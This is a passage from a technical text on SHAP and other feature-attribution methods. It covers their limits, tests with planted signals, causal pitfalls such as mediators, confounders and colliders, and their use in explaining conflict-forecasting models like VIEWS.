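*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches an impossibility result from the opposite direction. It shows that even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, giving each feature its own number fails to represent the function. It proposes attributions for groups of features instead, which fits the earlier advice to report one figure for features that carry the same information.

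### Asking the model directly

Someone with access to the model can often skip the inference. To learn whether a slightly worse drought would raise the forecast, an analyst can enter a slightly worse drought and run the model. The method is crude, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it works for the question of whether the output responds to a feature at all. They run the model at $n$ random values of the feature within a distance $\delta$ of the case. If the output never changes faster than a rate $L$, and a change of size $\varepsilon$ is the smallest that matters, the chance of detecting a real response is at least

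$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and the test never reports a response that isn't there. Take a rate of 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output. Each run then has a 40% chance of detecting the response, so five runs detect it 92% of the time.

The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features may matter only in combination. With ten features and the same settings, Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. That is feasible for a fast model, but testing a hundred features this way would not be. The guarantee also depends on a limit to how fast the output can change. A tree ensemble has no such limit, so its forecast could jump within a narrow range that contains none of the random values.

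Direct queries work where attributions fail because they start from a specific question. "Does the model rely on drought?" is too vague to test, but a single run of the model is enough to test whether the forecast would fall below 50% if rainfall were normal and nothing else changed.

### Tests with a known answer

For most models, nobody knows the correct explanation, so researchers build test cases where it is known. Higgs and colleagues used the Lorenz-63 system, three equations from early research on chaos that produce a path with two lobes. They trained a neural network to forecast the system's three variables a short time ahead, and it accounted for 99.99% of the variation in the test data. Because they knew the equations, they could calculate how each variable affects the outcome and compare this with the explanations that seven methods gave for the network.

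The test needed three references because the methods fall into three families. One measures how fast the output changes with each input. Another multiplies that rate by the input's value, which amounts to a comparison with zero. The third, which includes SHAP and integrated gradients, compares the case with a baseline that the user chooses. Each family agreed best with the reference built for it. In the second and third families, excluding one unusual method, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with their own reference but only 0.19 to 0.33 with the other family's. The choice of reference mattered less for signs, which agreed 90% to 100% of the time with the matching reference and 65% to 76% with the other. A test that compares SHAP values with rates of change will therefore fail SHAP because the two measure different things.

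Higgs and colleagues also found that a network can forecast well even when its explanations are poor. Its explanations were furthest from the references on the stable lobes, where it forecast best. They were closer to the references in the unstable region between the lobes, where forecasts were worse. Small errors don't grow quickly on the lobes, so a network can misrepresent the relationships between the variables and still predict well there.

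The references describe the physical system, while SHAP describes the network, so this gap shouldn't be blamed on the explanation methods. If the network learned the wrong relationships, a faithful explanation of it should disagree with the physics. The study is therefore better evidence about what accurate models learn than about SHAP's fidelity. A forecasting model's good record doesn't show that its predictions are based on sensible relationships.

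Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, controlled what models relied on by planting signals in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital tag onto every image of a child who had not reached puberty, so a model could learn to use the tag instead of the bones. For other models, they added a striped pattern or blurred the background. To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they added it to clean images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many it then assigned to the class paired with the signal. They called a model spurious if more than 85% switched and normal if fewer than 10% did.

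They tested integrated gradients and three other gradient-based methods, but not SHAP. When they knew which signal to look for, they usually found the tag and the stripes highlighted. The methods did poorly on the blurred background, which the paper classes as a non-visible signal. They also often highlighted the tag in models that ignored it.

An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may have only ordinary images to inspect. The explanations for spurious and normal models differed on these images. For three of the four methods, their similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, where 1 means identical, which is weak or nearly weak by the paper's standard. But the engineer has no normal model to compare with, so this difference is of little use.

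The same paper reports a study in which 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without explanations, the median rating for a spurious model was 4 out of 5. With explanations but no warning about planted signals, it fell to 3, indicating doubt but not rejection. Even among people who had been warned, only those using TCAV, which tests for a concept the user names in advance, rejected the model, with a median rating of 2.

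*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) examined the same question and concluded, more hopefully, that some explanations may be effective even when the signal is unknown. It introduced a way to score any type of explainer on this task. Such a score can show that an explanation contains a trace of the fault, but the study of 200 people suggests that users may not notice the trace or understand what it means.

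### Faults that SHAP has helped to find

Explanations do sometimes expose faults that nobody was looking for. The clearest SHAP example is in the final version of the TreeSHAP paper, *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020). Lundberg and colleagues trained a model on a year of hospital data to predict how long procedures would take, then simulated its use over the next three years.

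They explained the model's errors instead of its predictions. Once a procedure is over, the difference between its predicted and actual duration gives a loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was. SHAP can divide this loss among the features, just as it divides a prediction. A positive value means the feature increased the error, and a negative value means it reduced the error. Plotting a feature's SHAP values over time shows when the feature stops reducing the error.

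To test the method, Lundberg and colleagues swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the simulated deployment. The model's overall loss did not reveal the swap, because the room was only one of many features and ordinary variation in errors hid the change. But the plot for one of the swapped rooms clearly showed when the swap began.

The other two discoveries are stronger evidence, because nobody had planted them. The plot for general anaesthesia showed a brief spike in error, caused by a temporary configuration problem in the hospital's electronic records. The feature for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, reduced the model's error at first but gradually began to increase it. The data for this feature was correct, but the model was out of date because changes in technology and staffing had altered how long a treatment for the condition took.

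This kind of use avoids the problem raised by the impossibility theorem, because the analysts used SHAP values only to choose which records to check. They drew their conclusion from the records, so they didn't need the values to prove anything about the model's behaviour near a single case. The method works only after outcomes are known, so it can't flag the first bad forecast in advance. It also requires someone to review a plot for every feature or set up an alarm.

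SHAP can help find mislabelled data. If a few cases have very large losses, and the features that usually reduce the loss all increase it, the recorded outcomes may be wrong. A summary chart can also point to data leakage, which occurs when a feature contains information from after the prediction. Suppose a conflict dataset includes a count of displaced people that clerks revise once fighting has started. A model trained on the revised figures would look very accurate in testing, and the count would probably dominate its SHAP chart. Someone who knew when the clerks revised the count could recognise the leak, but displacement would otherwise look like a sensible predictor of violence.

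Shortcuts are easiest to find when they look absurd. Adebayo and colleagues mention a case in which LIME showed an image classifier identifying wolves by the snow behind them. They also cite a model for hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Most people can see that snow isn't part of a wolf, but only someone who knows the hospital would see why the scanner might predict a fracture. Successes like these also tend to become famous, while the shortcuts that analysts miss go unpublished, so the famous cases are a poor guide to how often explanations work.

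### Three checks on an attribution

The quickest check is to change a feature's value, rerun the model and see whether the forecast changes as people would expect from the explanation. The table of eight predictions already includes one version of this test for the original district, in which each feature in turn takes values from the background data while the other two stay the same.

| Feature replaced | Average forecast afterwards | Fall, in points | SHAP value |
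|---|---|---|---|
| Recent deaths | 22% | 38 | 28 |
| Low trust | 40% | 20 | 12 |
| Drought | 42% | 18 | 10 |

The order is the same, which is reassuring. The drops are larger than the SHAP values because replacing a feature removes all of every interaction it takes part in, while SHAP credits it with only a share of each. For the border crossing, the same test would reveal the problem, because replacing the crossing's value lowers the average forecast from 1 to 0.5, while replacing the market's value leaves it at 1.

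Lundberg and colleagues run such tests on a larger scale, keeping or removing the highest-ranked features and measuring the effect on the output. These tests can overstate how well SHAP performs, because they fill in removed features from background data, as SHAP does when it calculates its values. An analyst should therefore also test specific changes that matter to the decision, such as normal rainfall or half as many deaths. Higgs and colleagues warn that changing one input alone can produce a physically impossible state, and suggest changing linked inputs together. In the district, these could be rainfall, river levels and crop prices.

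One test is to remove a feature and retrain the model. If a model trained without drought predicts much worse than one trained with it, drought contains information that the other features lack. The comparison should use several models of each kind, since accuracy varies a little from one training run to the next.

If accuracy holds up, the original model may still have relied on the removed feature. In the earlier example, the model used only last year's violence, and drought matched violence in 90% of districts. A model retrained without the violence column could use drought instead and give the same output in those districts, even though the original model used nothing but violence. Retraining therefore tests whether other features can replace the one removed. Whether the original model uses a feature can be tested by altering that feature in the original model, without retraining.

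An analyst can test explanations by planting a known signal in the training data, as Adebayo and colleagues did with images. For a model that forecasts violence by district, the analyst adds a meaningless column, such as a report code, and sets it to 1 for most of the districts that later had violence and 0 for most of the others. After training a copy of the model on this data, the analyst takes districts with low forecasts, changes their code to 1 and counts how many become high-risk. If nearly all of them do, the copy relies on the code, and a useful explanation should rank it near the top for districts whose code is 1. To check for false alarms, the analyst trains a second copy with the codes shuffled at random. Explanations of this copy should attribute almost nothing to the code.

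A planted signal is easy to spot in a single column with an odd name, like the hospital tag. A harder test spreads the signal over several ordinary features, for example by rounding death tolls and rainfall figures slightly differently in the violent districts. The analyst who planted the signal should then give the charts to a colleague who doesn't know about it and ask whether the model is fit to use. If the colleague approves the test model, the office has learned that its review would miss this kind of fault in the real one.

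## Reading attributions for causes

Even a SHAP chart that passes all these checks describes only the model. An official deciding how to spend a budget wants to know what a reform or a deployment would do in the district, but changing the feature that adds most to a forecast may not affect the outcome.

Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, set the two quantities side by side. SHAP divides up $f(x) - f_{\text{base}}$, the gap between a prediction and the base value. Someone choosing an action needs

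$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a_1) - Y(a_0) \mid X = x]$$

where $Y$ is the real outcome, $a_1$ the action and $a_0$ the alternative. This is the effect of an intervention in the world, not just on the model's inputs. Getting from the first quantity to the second takes knowledge of what causes what, and a prediction model doesn't contain that.

### A cause that works through another feature

Suppose half of a country's districts are badly governed. Bad governance raises the chance of recent violence from 20% to 80%. Recent violence raises the risk of future violence from 10% to 60%, and governance affects future violence in no other way. Recent violence is a mediator, a step on the path from a cause to its outcome. A model trained on both features can predict future violence from recent violence alone, because governance adds no information once recent violence is known.

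For a badly governed district with recent violence, the forecast is 60% and the base value is 35%, which leaves 25 points to divide.

| Features treated as known | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 35% |
| Bad governance | 35% | 50% |
| Recent violence | 60% | 60% |
| Both | 60% | 60% |

Marginal SHAP gives governance 0 points and violence 25. Conditional SHAP gives governance 7.5 points, the average of the 15 it adds when it is included first and the 0 it adds when it is included second. Violence gets the other 17.5.

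Suppose a reform gives all the badly governed districts good government. Their average risk is 50% today, and it would be 20% once violence had fallen to the level of the well-governed districts. The reform would cut their average risk by 30 percentage points, but an official who relied on the marginal chart would cancel it. The chart correctly describes the model, whose forecasts would change only after violence fell.

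Dillon and colleagues built the same problem into their simulated subscription business. Sales calls raise renewals both directly and by leading to further interactions with the customer. With both features in the model, SHAP assigned most of the effect of sales calls to interactions and so understated how much calls raise renewals. A model trained on sales calls alone came closer to the true effect.

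Dropping recent violence from the conflict model would have a similar result. The model would have to use governance, and would forecast 50% for badly governed districts and 20% for the others, a difference equal to the effect of the reform. But it would forecast less accurately, because it would give badly governed districts the same forecast whether or not they were at peace.

### A cause that the feature and the outcome share

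A confounder is something that affects both a feature and the outcome, so the two move together even if neither affects the other. Peacekeepers are a natural example, because commanders send them where they expect trouble. In this invented country, half the districts are tense.

| District | Chance of having peacekeepers | Risk with them | Risk without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 80% | 40% | 60% |
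| Calm | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Peacekeepers lower the risk by 20 points in tense districts and make no difference in calm ones. A model whose only input is whether peacekeepers are present will forecast 34% for districts that have them and 20% for districts that don't, because four-fifths of the districts with peacekeepers are tense. The base value is 27%, so the presence of peacekeepers has a SHAP value of +7 points. If a minister withdrew them because of that value, the average risk in those districts would rise from 34% to 50%.

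In Dillon and colleagues' version, sales staff give the largest discounts to customers they expect to lose. The model therefore learned to associate large discounts with fewer renewals, even though discounts slightly increase renewals in the simulation.

Measuring the confounder helps. If the conflict model also includes district tension as an input, marginal SHAP assigns a value of −6 points to peacekeepers in a tense district that has them. The sign is now right, but the size is still well short of 20.

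The sign of an attribution can still be wrong when the confounders are in the data. In Dillon and colleagues' simulation, advertising has no effect on renewals, but the company advertises more to heavy users and around product upgrades, and both usage and upgrades do affect renewals. The model had all three features, but it relied heavily on advertising because it summarised the other two, and SHAP showed advertising raising renewals. Readers would probably believe this, because few managers would question a chart showing that advertising works, whereas an engineer would object to one showing that bugs please customers.

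### A feature that explains away a symptom

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate a different error with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. In their simplified formula, the reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise. Fifteen percent of patients have diabetes. Given a reading of 125, the formula implies about an 81% chance of diabetes for someone who ate 30 grams and about 3% for someone who ate 60, because the larger breakfast accounts for more of the reading.

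In this example, breakfast and diabetes are unrelated, but both affect the glucose reading. Holding a common effect, or collider, fixed creates an association between its causes. At a given glucose reading, an accurate model therefore lowers its forecast of diabetes as carbohydrates go up, and a large breakfast gets a negative Shapley value. That value is not evidence that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

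The error is harder to spot when the feature does matter. In Martin and Haufe's second simulation, a high body mass index got negative Shapley values even though it is associated with a higher risk of diabetes. The model also had two measures of blood sugar, which depend on both weight and diabetes. A conflict model could go wrong in the same way if it estimated current violence from the number of news reports and the number of journalists present. For a given number of reports, the model would estimate less violence when more journalists were present, and a reader of the SHAP chart could wrongly conclude that sending journalists reduces violence.

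### Asymmetric Shapley values: restricting the orders

Two variants of SHAP are meant to build causal knowledge into the explanation. One of them, *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019), keeps the conditional value function but changes which feature orders count, normally dropping any order that puts an effect before its known cause.

In the governance example, only one order is left. Governance joins first and gets 50 − 35 = 15 points, and violence gets the remaining 10. The attributions still add up to 25, but the method no longer satisfies symmetry, the rule that features with equal contributions get equal credit.

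Asymmetric Shapley values let the user supply a partial causal ordering instead of a full causal diagram. For a model that predicts income from census data, Frye and colleagues specified only that age, sex, race and native country come before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one. Sex predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, and the new ordering attributed to sex the predictive information it shares with them.

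They also showed that the reverse order can expose a hidden advantage, using two versions of a simulated university. In the first, gender affected admission only through the choice of department, which they treated as fair. In the second, men also benefited from referrals that the data did not record. With department placed before gender, gender got almost no credit in the first version and clearly more in the second.

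Putting violence before governance changes governance's attribution from 15 to 0. The review of *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2020) at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, listed when to use which order as an unaddressed concern. An analyst who chooses the order after seeing both results could support either conclusion about governance.

Restricting the orders can also make the calculation easier. In *Beyond Shapley*, Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) studied data in which one feature influences all the others and the features have no other links. Conditional SHAP is intractable for such data, even when the model uses only one feature. Asymmetric values can be computed in polynomial time for simple models such as decision trees, provided the same diagram supplies both the probabilities and the causal order. Companeetz and colleagues caution that the arrows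 in a diagram of probabilities don't necessarily point from cause to effect.

### Causal Shapley values: changing the value function

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders and replace the value function with

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

The *do* notation, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone sets the known features rather than only observing them, as in the conditional version. Setting a feature changes its downstream effects but not its causes.

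If governance causes violence, this makes no difference, and governance still gets 7.5 points. Suppose instead that an old civil war produced both the bad governance and the violence, at the same rates as before, and that governance itself has no effect. Setting governance then doesn't change violence, so the expected forecast stays at 35% and governance gets no credit. The table shows governance's share of the 25 points in each case.

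| Method | Governance causes violence | An old war causes both |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Asymmetric | 15 | 7.5 |
| Causal | 7.5 | 0 |
| *Actual fall in average risk from reform* | *30* | *0* |

The asymmetric method gives 7.5 in the last column because neither feature comes before the other, so both orders count.

Causal Shapley values require more knowledge than asymmetric ones. The user must supply a partial causal order and, for each group of features with no known order, specify whether a hidden common cause links them or they influence one another. The *shapr* software offers both methods and takes this information as input. The calculation also needs estimates of how the features vary together, which carry the same risk of error as in conditional SHAP.

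Heskes and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a model of bicycle rentals in Washington that made similar forecasts for a day in October and a day in December, both about 13°C. Marginal SHAP gave nearly the same explanation for both days, attributing the forecasts almost entirely to temperature. Causal Shapley values attributed them partly to the season, which reflects that 13°C is cool for October and mild for December. According to the NeurIPS review of *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), some reviewers were enthusiastic and others found the paper extremely hard to follow. The review also included a request for examples more complex than the bicycle rentals.

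*Causal SHAP* (2025) learns the causal diagram from the data before adjusting the attributions. But the two columns of the table above describe identical data on governance and violence, so no algorithm could determine from those two features alone whether reform would save lives or do nothing. More features sometimes help, but Frye and colleagues note that methods for discovering causal diagrams vary greatly in performance, and they advise using only causal information that an expert has verified.

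Causal Shapley values don't solve the breakfast problem either. Martin and Haufe found that they still give carbohydrates a negative value, because raising the carbohydrate figure lowers the model's output. Their own method, cc-Shapley, sets the other features by intervention but only observes the feature it is scoring, and it gives carbohydrates a value of zero. It needs a causal diagram, and its values generally don't add up to the prediction. Martin and Haufe don't present it as a guide to action, and it isn't one, because the glucose reading gets a high score even though lowering it would not cure the diabetes that raised it.

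### Why the answer is still a share of a prediction

In the first column of the table, the causal method uses the right diagram and a perfectly accurate model, but it attributes only 7.5 points to governance when reform has a 30-point effect. SHAP compares a badly governed district with the average district, and half of all districts are badly governed, so the 30-point difference between bad and good governance shrinks to 15. Averaging over the two feature orders halves it again, because governance adds nothing once violence is known. The asymmetric method avoids only the second halving.

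Both methods also explain the model's output, even if the model is wrong. The do-Shapley value avoids this by replacing $f(X)$ with the real outcome. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* speeds up the calculation by skipping redundant interventions, such as setting governance when the level of violence has already been set. It also proves that an analyst can test whether the data and the diagram determine all the required quantities by checking one feature at a time, rather than every coalition.

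The paper overstates what these values support when it gives "High family income increased acceptance probability by 10%" as an example. In the governance example, the do-Shapley value is again 7.5 points, but no comparison gives an increase of that size. Bad governance increased the risk by 30 points compared with good governance, or by 15 compared with the average district.

Georgiades and Varnava start from the action instead. Their causal attribution score requires the user to list possible actions and give each a baseline and a target level. If the only action is a change from good to bad governance, that change gets the full 30 points. If there are several actions that affect one another, Shapley's rule divides their joint effect, so each action's score is again a share of the total.

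They also asked which features explain why an effect is larger for some people than for others, and compared the answer with ordinary SHAP rankings. One dataset came from a Pennsylvania experiment that offered bonuses to unemployed people who found work. Having exactly one dependent ranked 13th for predicting how long people stayed unemployed, but second for explaining differences in the estimated effect of the bonus. That could help an agency decide whom to offer a bonus, though the estimates are unstable. For one typical claimant, the estimated effect on log unemployment duration was −0.075 in the main run but averaged −0.155 over five reruns, with a standard deviation of 0.120.

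### When a causal reading is defensible

In Dillon and colleagues' simulation, one feature, the state of the regional economy, had SHAP values that closely followed its true effect. It varied independently of the other features and of everything unmeasured that affected renewals. Dillon and colleagues say such independence is uncommon in features people want to act on, unless the data contains experiments. Sarpong and Commey similarly say that marginal SHAP suits causal reasoning only if someone could change each feature without changing the others.

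In the original three-feature district, drought comes closest to passing the test, because officials and militias don't control where rain falls. But a drought may also reduce trust in a government that fails to send food. The model would then assign part of drought's effect to low trust, as it assigned governance's effect to violence. Low trust and recent deaths fail the test more clearly, since bad policing or an old feud could affect either of them and also cause future violence.

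Even with ideal data, the effect is a difference between cases, so it can't be read from a single SHAP value. Suppose the country had assigned peacekeepers by lottery to half of its districts. A model whose only input was whether a district had peacekeepers would forecast 25% for districts with them and 35% for districts without. The SHAP values would be −5 and +5, and the effect is the 10-point difference between them.

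### From "predictive" to "driver" in policy papers

Most authors of applied papers know that SHAP isn't causal and say so. The slip tends to come later, when they turn to recommendations.

In *Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities*, Han (2026) trained a model on 83,359 US census tracts to predict how far each falls short of the national median for broadband subscriptions. Han then grouped the tracts by their SHAP values and matched the groups to federal programmes. Rurality and age contributed most to the predicted gap in one group of 12,826 tracts, almost all of them rural. Han writes that the "infrastructure focus" of the government's main programme for building networks is "well-suited to these areas".

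The model contains no data on infrastructure, as Han states. Being rural stands in for terrain, cost, competition between providers and much else, and the analysis can't separate them. The SHAP values are therefore not evidence for building networks in rural tracts, though that may well be the right policy. The name of another group, "Affordability-Limited Severe", has the same weakness. Income and education contributed most to the predictions in those tracts, but the features did not include the price of a connection.

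Han does write "associated" almost everywhere, lists the predictive nature of SHAP values first among nine limitations, and says that pilot programmes must test the proposed matches. The paper also uses the model to decide where to look first, which is sound and needs no causal claim. Choosing the 10% of tracts with the largest predicted gaps captured 38.0% of the national shortfall, compared with 35.2% when choosing by low income alone.

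Voukelatou, Miliou and colleagues (2021) offer a milder example in *Understanding peacefulness through the world news*. They used counts of news events to estimate the Global Peace Index, a yearly score of how peaceful each country is, and applied SHAP to find the "drivers of the predictions". That phrase is accurate, but they then treat the leading features as a profile of the country. For the United States, these included news of aerial weapons and of intentions to settle disputes, which they take as signs of "a powerful country in military, socioeconomic, and political terms".

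The data can't support much of a profile. For each country, the researchers had 13 yearly scores and an average of 87 kinds of news event. They joined the yearly scores with straight lines to make 145 monthly ones. With so few real observations, any kind of news that happened to drift in the same direction as the index could look important. Voukelatou and colleagues hope their work will help policymakers and peacekeepers, but they base that hope on the frequent estimates of the index and don't suggest that a government could become more peaceful by changing its news coverage.

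### Estimating what an action would do

A randomised experiment is the most reliable way to find out what to do. A government could introduce its reform in half of the badly governed districts, chosen by lottery, and compare later violence in the two halves. The lottery breaks any link between the reform and the districts' other characteristics, including those nobody has measured. If leaving out half of the districts is unacceptable, the government can randomise the order in which all the districts get the reform.

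Where an experiment is impossible, part of the variation may still be close to random. Dillon and colleagues list three designs for such natural experiments:

- *Instrumental variables* use a random nudge towards the action, such as an email that encourages some customers to try a new feature. The nudge must affect the outcome only through the action.
- *Difference-in-differences* suits an action that reaches some groups before others. It compares the change in the early groups with the change in those still waiting, and assumes that both would otherwise have followed the same trend.
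- *Regression discontinuity* uses a sharp cut-off, such as a subsidy for families below a certain income. Families just above and just below the line should be similar in everything but the subsidy, so the method measures the effect near the line and not elsewhere.

Han proposes the last two for broadband, using the thresholds for subsidies and the dates on which new networks arrive.

An analyst who has only ordinary records and no natural experiment can adjust for confounders. Double machine learning does this with any kind of prediction model. The analyst trains one model to predict the action from the confounders and another to predict the outcome from the same confounders, then relates the first model's errors to the second's.

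In the peacekeeping example, the first model predicts an 80% chance that a tense district has peacekeepers, and the second predicts a 44% risk of violence there. Tense districts with peacekeepers have 20 points more peacekeeping than predicted and 4 points less violence. Those without have 80 points less peacekeeping and 16 points more violence. In calm districts, the risk is 10% with or without peacekeepers. A line fitted to the leftovers from all districts gives a 10-point reduction in risk from peacekeepers, which is the true average effect across tense and calm districts. In Dillon and colleagues' data, the same method correctly found no evidence that advertising affects renewals.

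The method fails if the analyst can't measure the confounder. Without data on tension, it would estimate that peacekeepers raise the risk by 14 points. Its estimate of a large negative effect for the discounts was wrong for the same reason, because the data did not include how much each customer needed the product. In such cases a causal method is no better than the SHAP chart, and it may be more dangerous because its output looks like a valid causal estimate.

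Analysts also have to decide which variables not to adjust for. Adjusting for recent violence would reduce the estimated effect of governance from 30 points to zero, because it removes the path through which governance works. Dillon and colleagues suggest that adjusting is generally safer when in doubt, since a wrong adjustment tends to hide or split up a real effect, while a missing one tends to create a false one. The breakfast example is an exception, because adjusting for the glucose reading creates the false effect. Hiding a real effect is also not always the less harmful mistake, since it could lead a government to cancel a governance reform that would have worked.

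SHAP can help prepare a causal analysis. Its charts can group features that carry overlapping information about the outcome, and Dillon and colleagues use these groups to find candidates for adjustment. But deciding whether each candidate is a confounder, a mediator or a collider takes someone who knows how commanders choose where to send peacekeepers.

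## Explaining forecasts of conflict

Governments and aid organisations use systems like the one in the invented district example to anticipate violence. A prominent one is the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. Its team publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead.

Little is public about how governments use these forecasts. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to a funder on work done in 2025, states that the British, German and Canadian governments use them for internal planning, but that the team is "rarely made privy" to how because of political sensitivities. The exception is the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which is working with the team on a protocol that would feed the forecasts automatically into decisions about food crises. The financing scheme the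 protocol is meant for had not yet started when PRIO reported.

Some users want explanations as well as forecasts. In *Fast forward*, Canada's Department of National Defence offers prizes of up to $150,000 for the best combinations of forecasts and machine-generated explanations. Forecasters already publish some explanations, and *The geometry of conflict* (2026) mentions two examples. ACLED, an organisation that records political violence and protest worldwide, has a feature called "What's driving the forecasts?" in its Conflict Alert System (CAST). The ConflictForecast team shows which news topics raise or lower a country's predicted risk. Because decisions made with forecasts are mostly secret, the evidence about such explanations comes almost entirely from what forecasters publish.

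### Communal violence in West Africa

*The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction* (Mittermaier and Gottwick, 2026) uses SHAP to compare two theories of communal violence. Communal violence is fighting between non-state groups, each with a shared communal identity, such as farmers and herders in Nigeria. One theory emphasises the environment, especially competition for land and water, while the other emphasises governance, including favouritism, unclear land rights and the strength of local leaders.

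They divided West Africa into cells about 55 km across and forecast whether each would have any communal violence in a three-month period. They developed random forests, a type of tree ensemble, on data from 2012 to 2019 and tested them on data from 2020. The features came in four groups.

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Base | Population density and night-time light, a rough measure of wealth |
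| Environment | Vegetation, temperature, rainfall, soil moisture, farm production, land cover, surveys on climate impacts and food insecurity |
| Governance | National governance scores, surveys of trust in local government and traditional leaders, ethnic groups, remoteness |
| Conflict | Current, nearby and past violence |

Violence occurred in about 3% of observations, so a model that never predicted it would be right about 97% of the time. Mittermaier and Gottwick therefore scored the forecasts by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of predictions of violence that are correct, and recall is the share of violent cases that the model predicts. Random guessing would have scored about 0.06 in 2020, when around 6% of cells had violence in each quarter.

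When the base model had no conflict history, adding either environmental or governance features improved the forecasts, and the environmental ones helped more. Once conflict history was included, neither group made a real difference. Rerunning the same random forest with a different random seed often changed the score more than changing the features did.

Mittermaier and Gottwick concluded that comparing accuracy reveals differences only between artificially limited models, so they turned to SHAP. For the model that used all four groups of features, they summed the SHAP values within each group and averaged the absolute values of the totals. Governance contributed significantly more than environment. Within governance, trust in local government and trust in traditional leaders had the largest effects on forecasts for the first quarter of 2020. The leading environmental feature was the share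 of farmland lost over the past five years.

These results are compatible because a forest can use trust surveys to make forecasts it could have made equally well from past violence. Mittermaier and Gottwick's explanation is that past violence already reflects the effects of governance and environment, as it did for governance in the earlier example of mediation. They argue that including governance and environment as features moves some of the credit from past violence "back to its root causes", which lets researchers compare theories.

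### What the governance ranking supports

The ranking supports the claim that one model's forecasts for 2020 varied more with the governance features than with the environmental ones. Mittermaier and Gottwick acknowledge that such explanations hold only for the world as represented in the model. But they also call governance "the stronger of the two explanations", which needs more evidence if it is a claim about communal violence itself.

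The ranking should hold up when the analysis is rerun. The published chart has 95% intervals from bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples data to measure how much a result varies. The paper doesn't specify what was resampled. If it was the forecasts of a single forest, the intervals leave out the variation from retraining, which was large enough to obscure the differences in accuracy. Retraining the forest with, say, 25 different seeds would show whether governance always ranks highest. Repeating the test on other years would show whether 2020 was typical.

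Some of the credit for governance could also come from how random forests work. At each split in a tree, the algorithm usually considers only a random subset of the features. If conflict history isn't among them, a feature that closely follows past violence is a good substitute. How much credit moves from violence to governance therefore depends partly on the size of the subset, a technical setting unrelated to the root causes of conflict. An analyst could vary the setting to see whether the ranking changes.

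Correlated features are also hard to assign to a single group. A national governance score is the same in every cell of a country, so a forest can use it to tell Nigeria from its neighbours. The governance group might then get credit for any other difference between the countries, including climate. Remoteness is in the governance group because it represents the government's reach, but remote cells may also have different vegetation and fewer reporters. Moving such features to another group, or leaving them out, would test how much the ranking depends on them. The paper also doesn't state its value function, and conditional SHAP could credit governance features that the forest never uses.

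*Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (2026) also reports SHAP values by group. Economic conditions and agricultural climate together account for about 57% of the total, and conflict for roughly 13%. But some of the economic share may stem from conflict, since fighting that closes markets can raise food prices.

Adding up features' SHAP values can also give a different result from scoring the features as a group. In the original district, drought and low trust have SHAP values of 10 and 12 points, which add up to 22. If they are treated as one player, they get 21, because the three-way interaction of 6 points is split equally between two players instead of three. The difference is small here, but it could change a close ranking in a model with strong interactions.

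None of these checks would show that bad governance causes communal violence. People may lose trust in a local government because it failed to protect them from an earlier attack, and farmland may fall out of use because farmers have fled. In both cases, the violence would have caused the change in the feature. Surveys taken before a cell's first recorded violence would help rule this out, but a causal claim would still need one of the research designs described in the previous section.

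### Five other systems

Other forecasters have explained their models in different ways. The last column of the table lists their published evidence that the explanations match the models.

| System | What it forecasts | Explanation | Evidence of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal Cube | Irregular changes of national leader | SHAP values | None in the abstract |
| Italian early-warning system | Weekly deaths by country | Integrated gradients | None; user studies planned |
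| VIEWS | Monthly deaths in armed conflict | Surrogate models | Share of variation in the forecasts reproduced |
| DynAttn | Monthly deaths in armed conflict | Gates, removal tests and elasticities | The last two run the altered model directly |
| Machine Learning for Peace | New high-level US travel advisories | Ranking of ten features | None |

Crystal Cube forecasts irregular leadership change, such as the removal of a leader by a coup, a rebellion or mass protest. According to *Explainable Forecasts of Disruptive Events Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, an abstract posted by the GDELT Project, Crystal Cube's developers use SHAP to explain individual forecasts from a neural network. They combine the explanations separately for correct alarms, false alarms, missed events and correct forecasts of no event. This is a sensible way to look for faults. For example, if SHAP attributes much more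 of the forecast to protests in false alarms than in correct ones, the network may be giving protests too much weight. But because there are few real events, the averages for correct alarms and missed events are based on few cases.

In *Integrating XAI for Predictive Conflict Analytics*, Macis, Tagliapietra and colleagues describe a system they developed with Italy's foreign ministry. A neural network takes 48 weeks of ACLED event counts, broken down by type, and forecasts deaths over the next 12 weeks. The researchers explained its forecasts with integrated gradients. If the baseline were all zeros, clashes would get no attribution in a week without any, so they used average values as the baseline to let an absence of unrest receive attribution too.

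They found that some types of event mattered consistently across countries, and that recent weeks mattered only slightly more than older ones. However, they scaled the scores so that the top feature in every country gets 1, which hides whether the inputs change a country's forecast a little or a lot.

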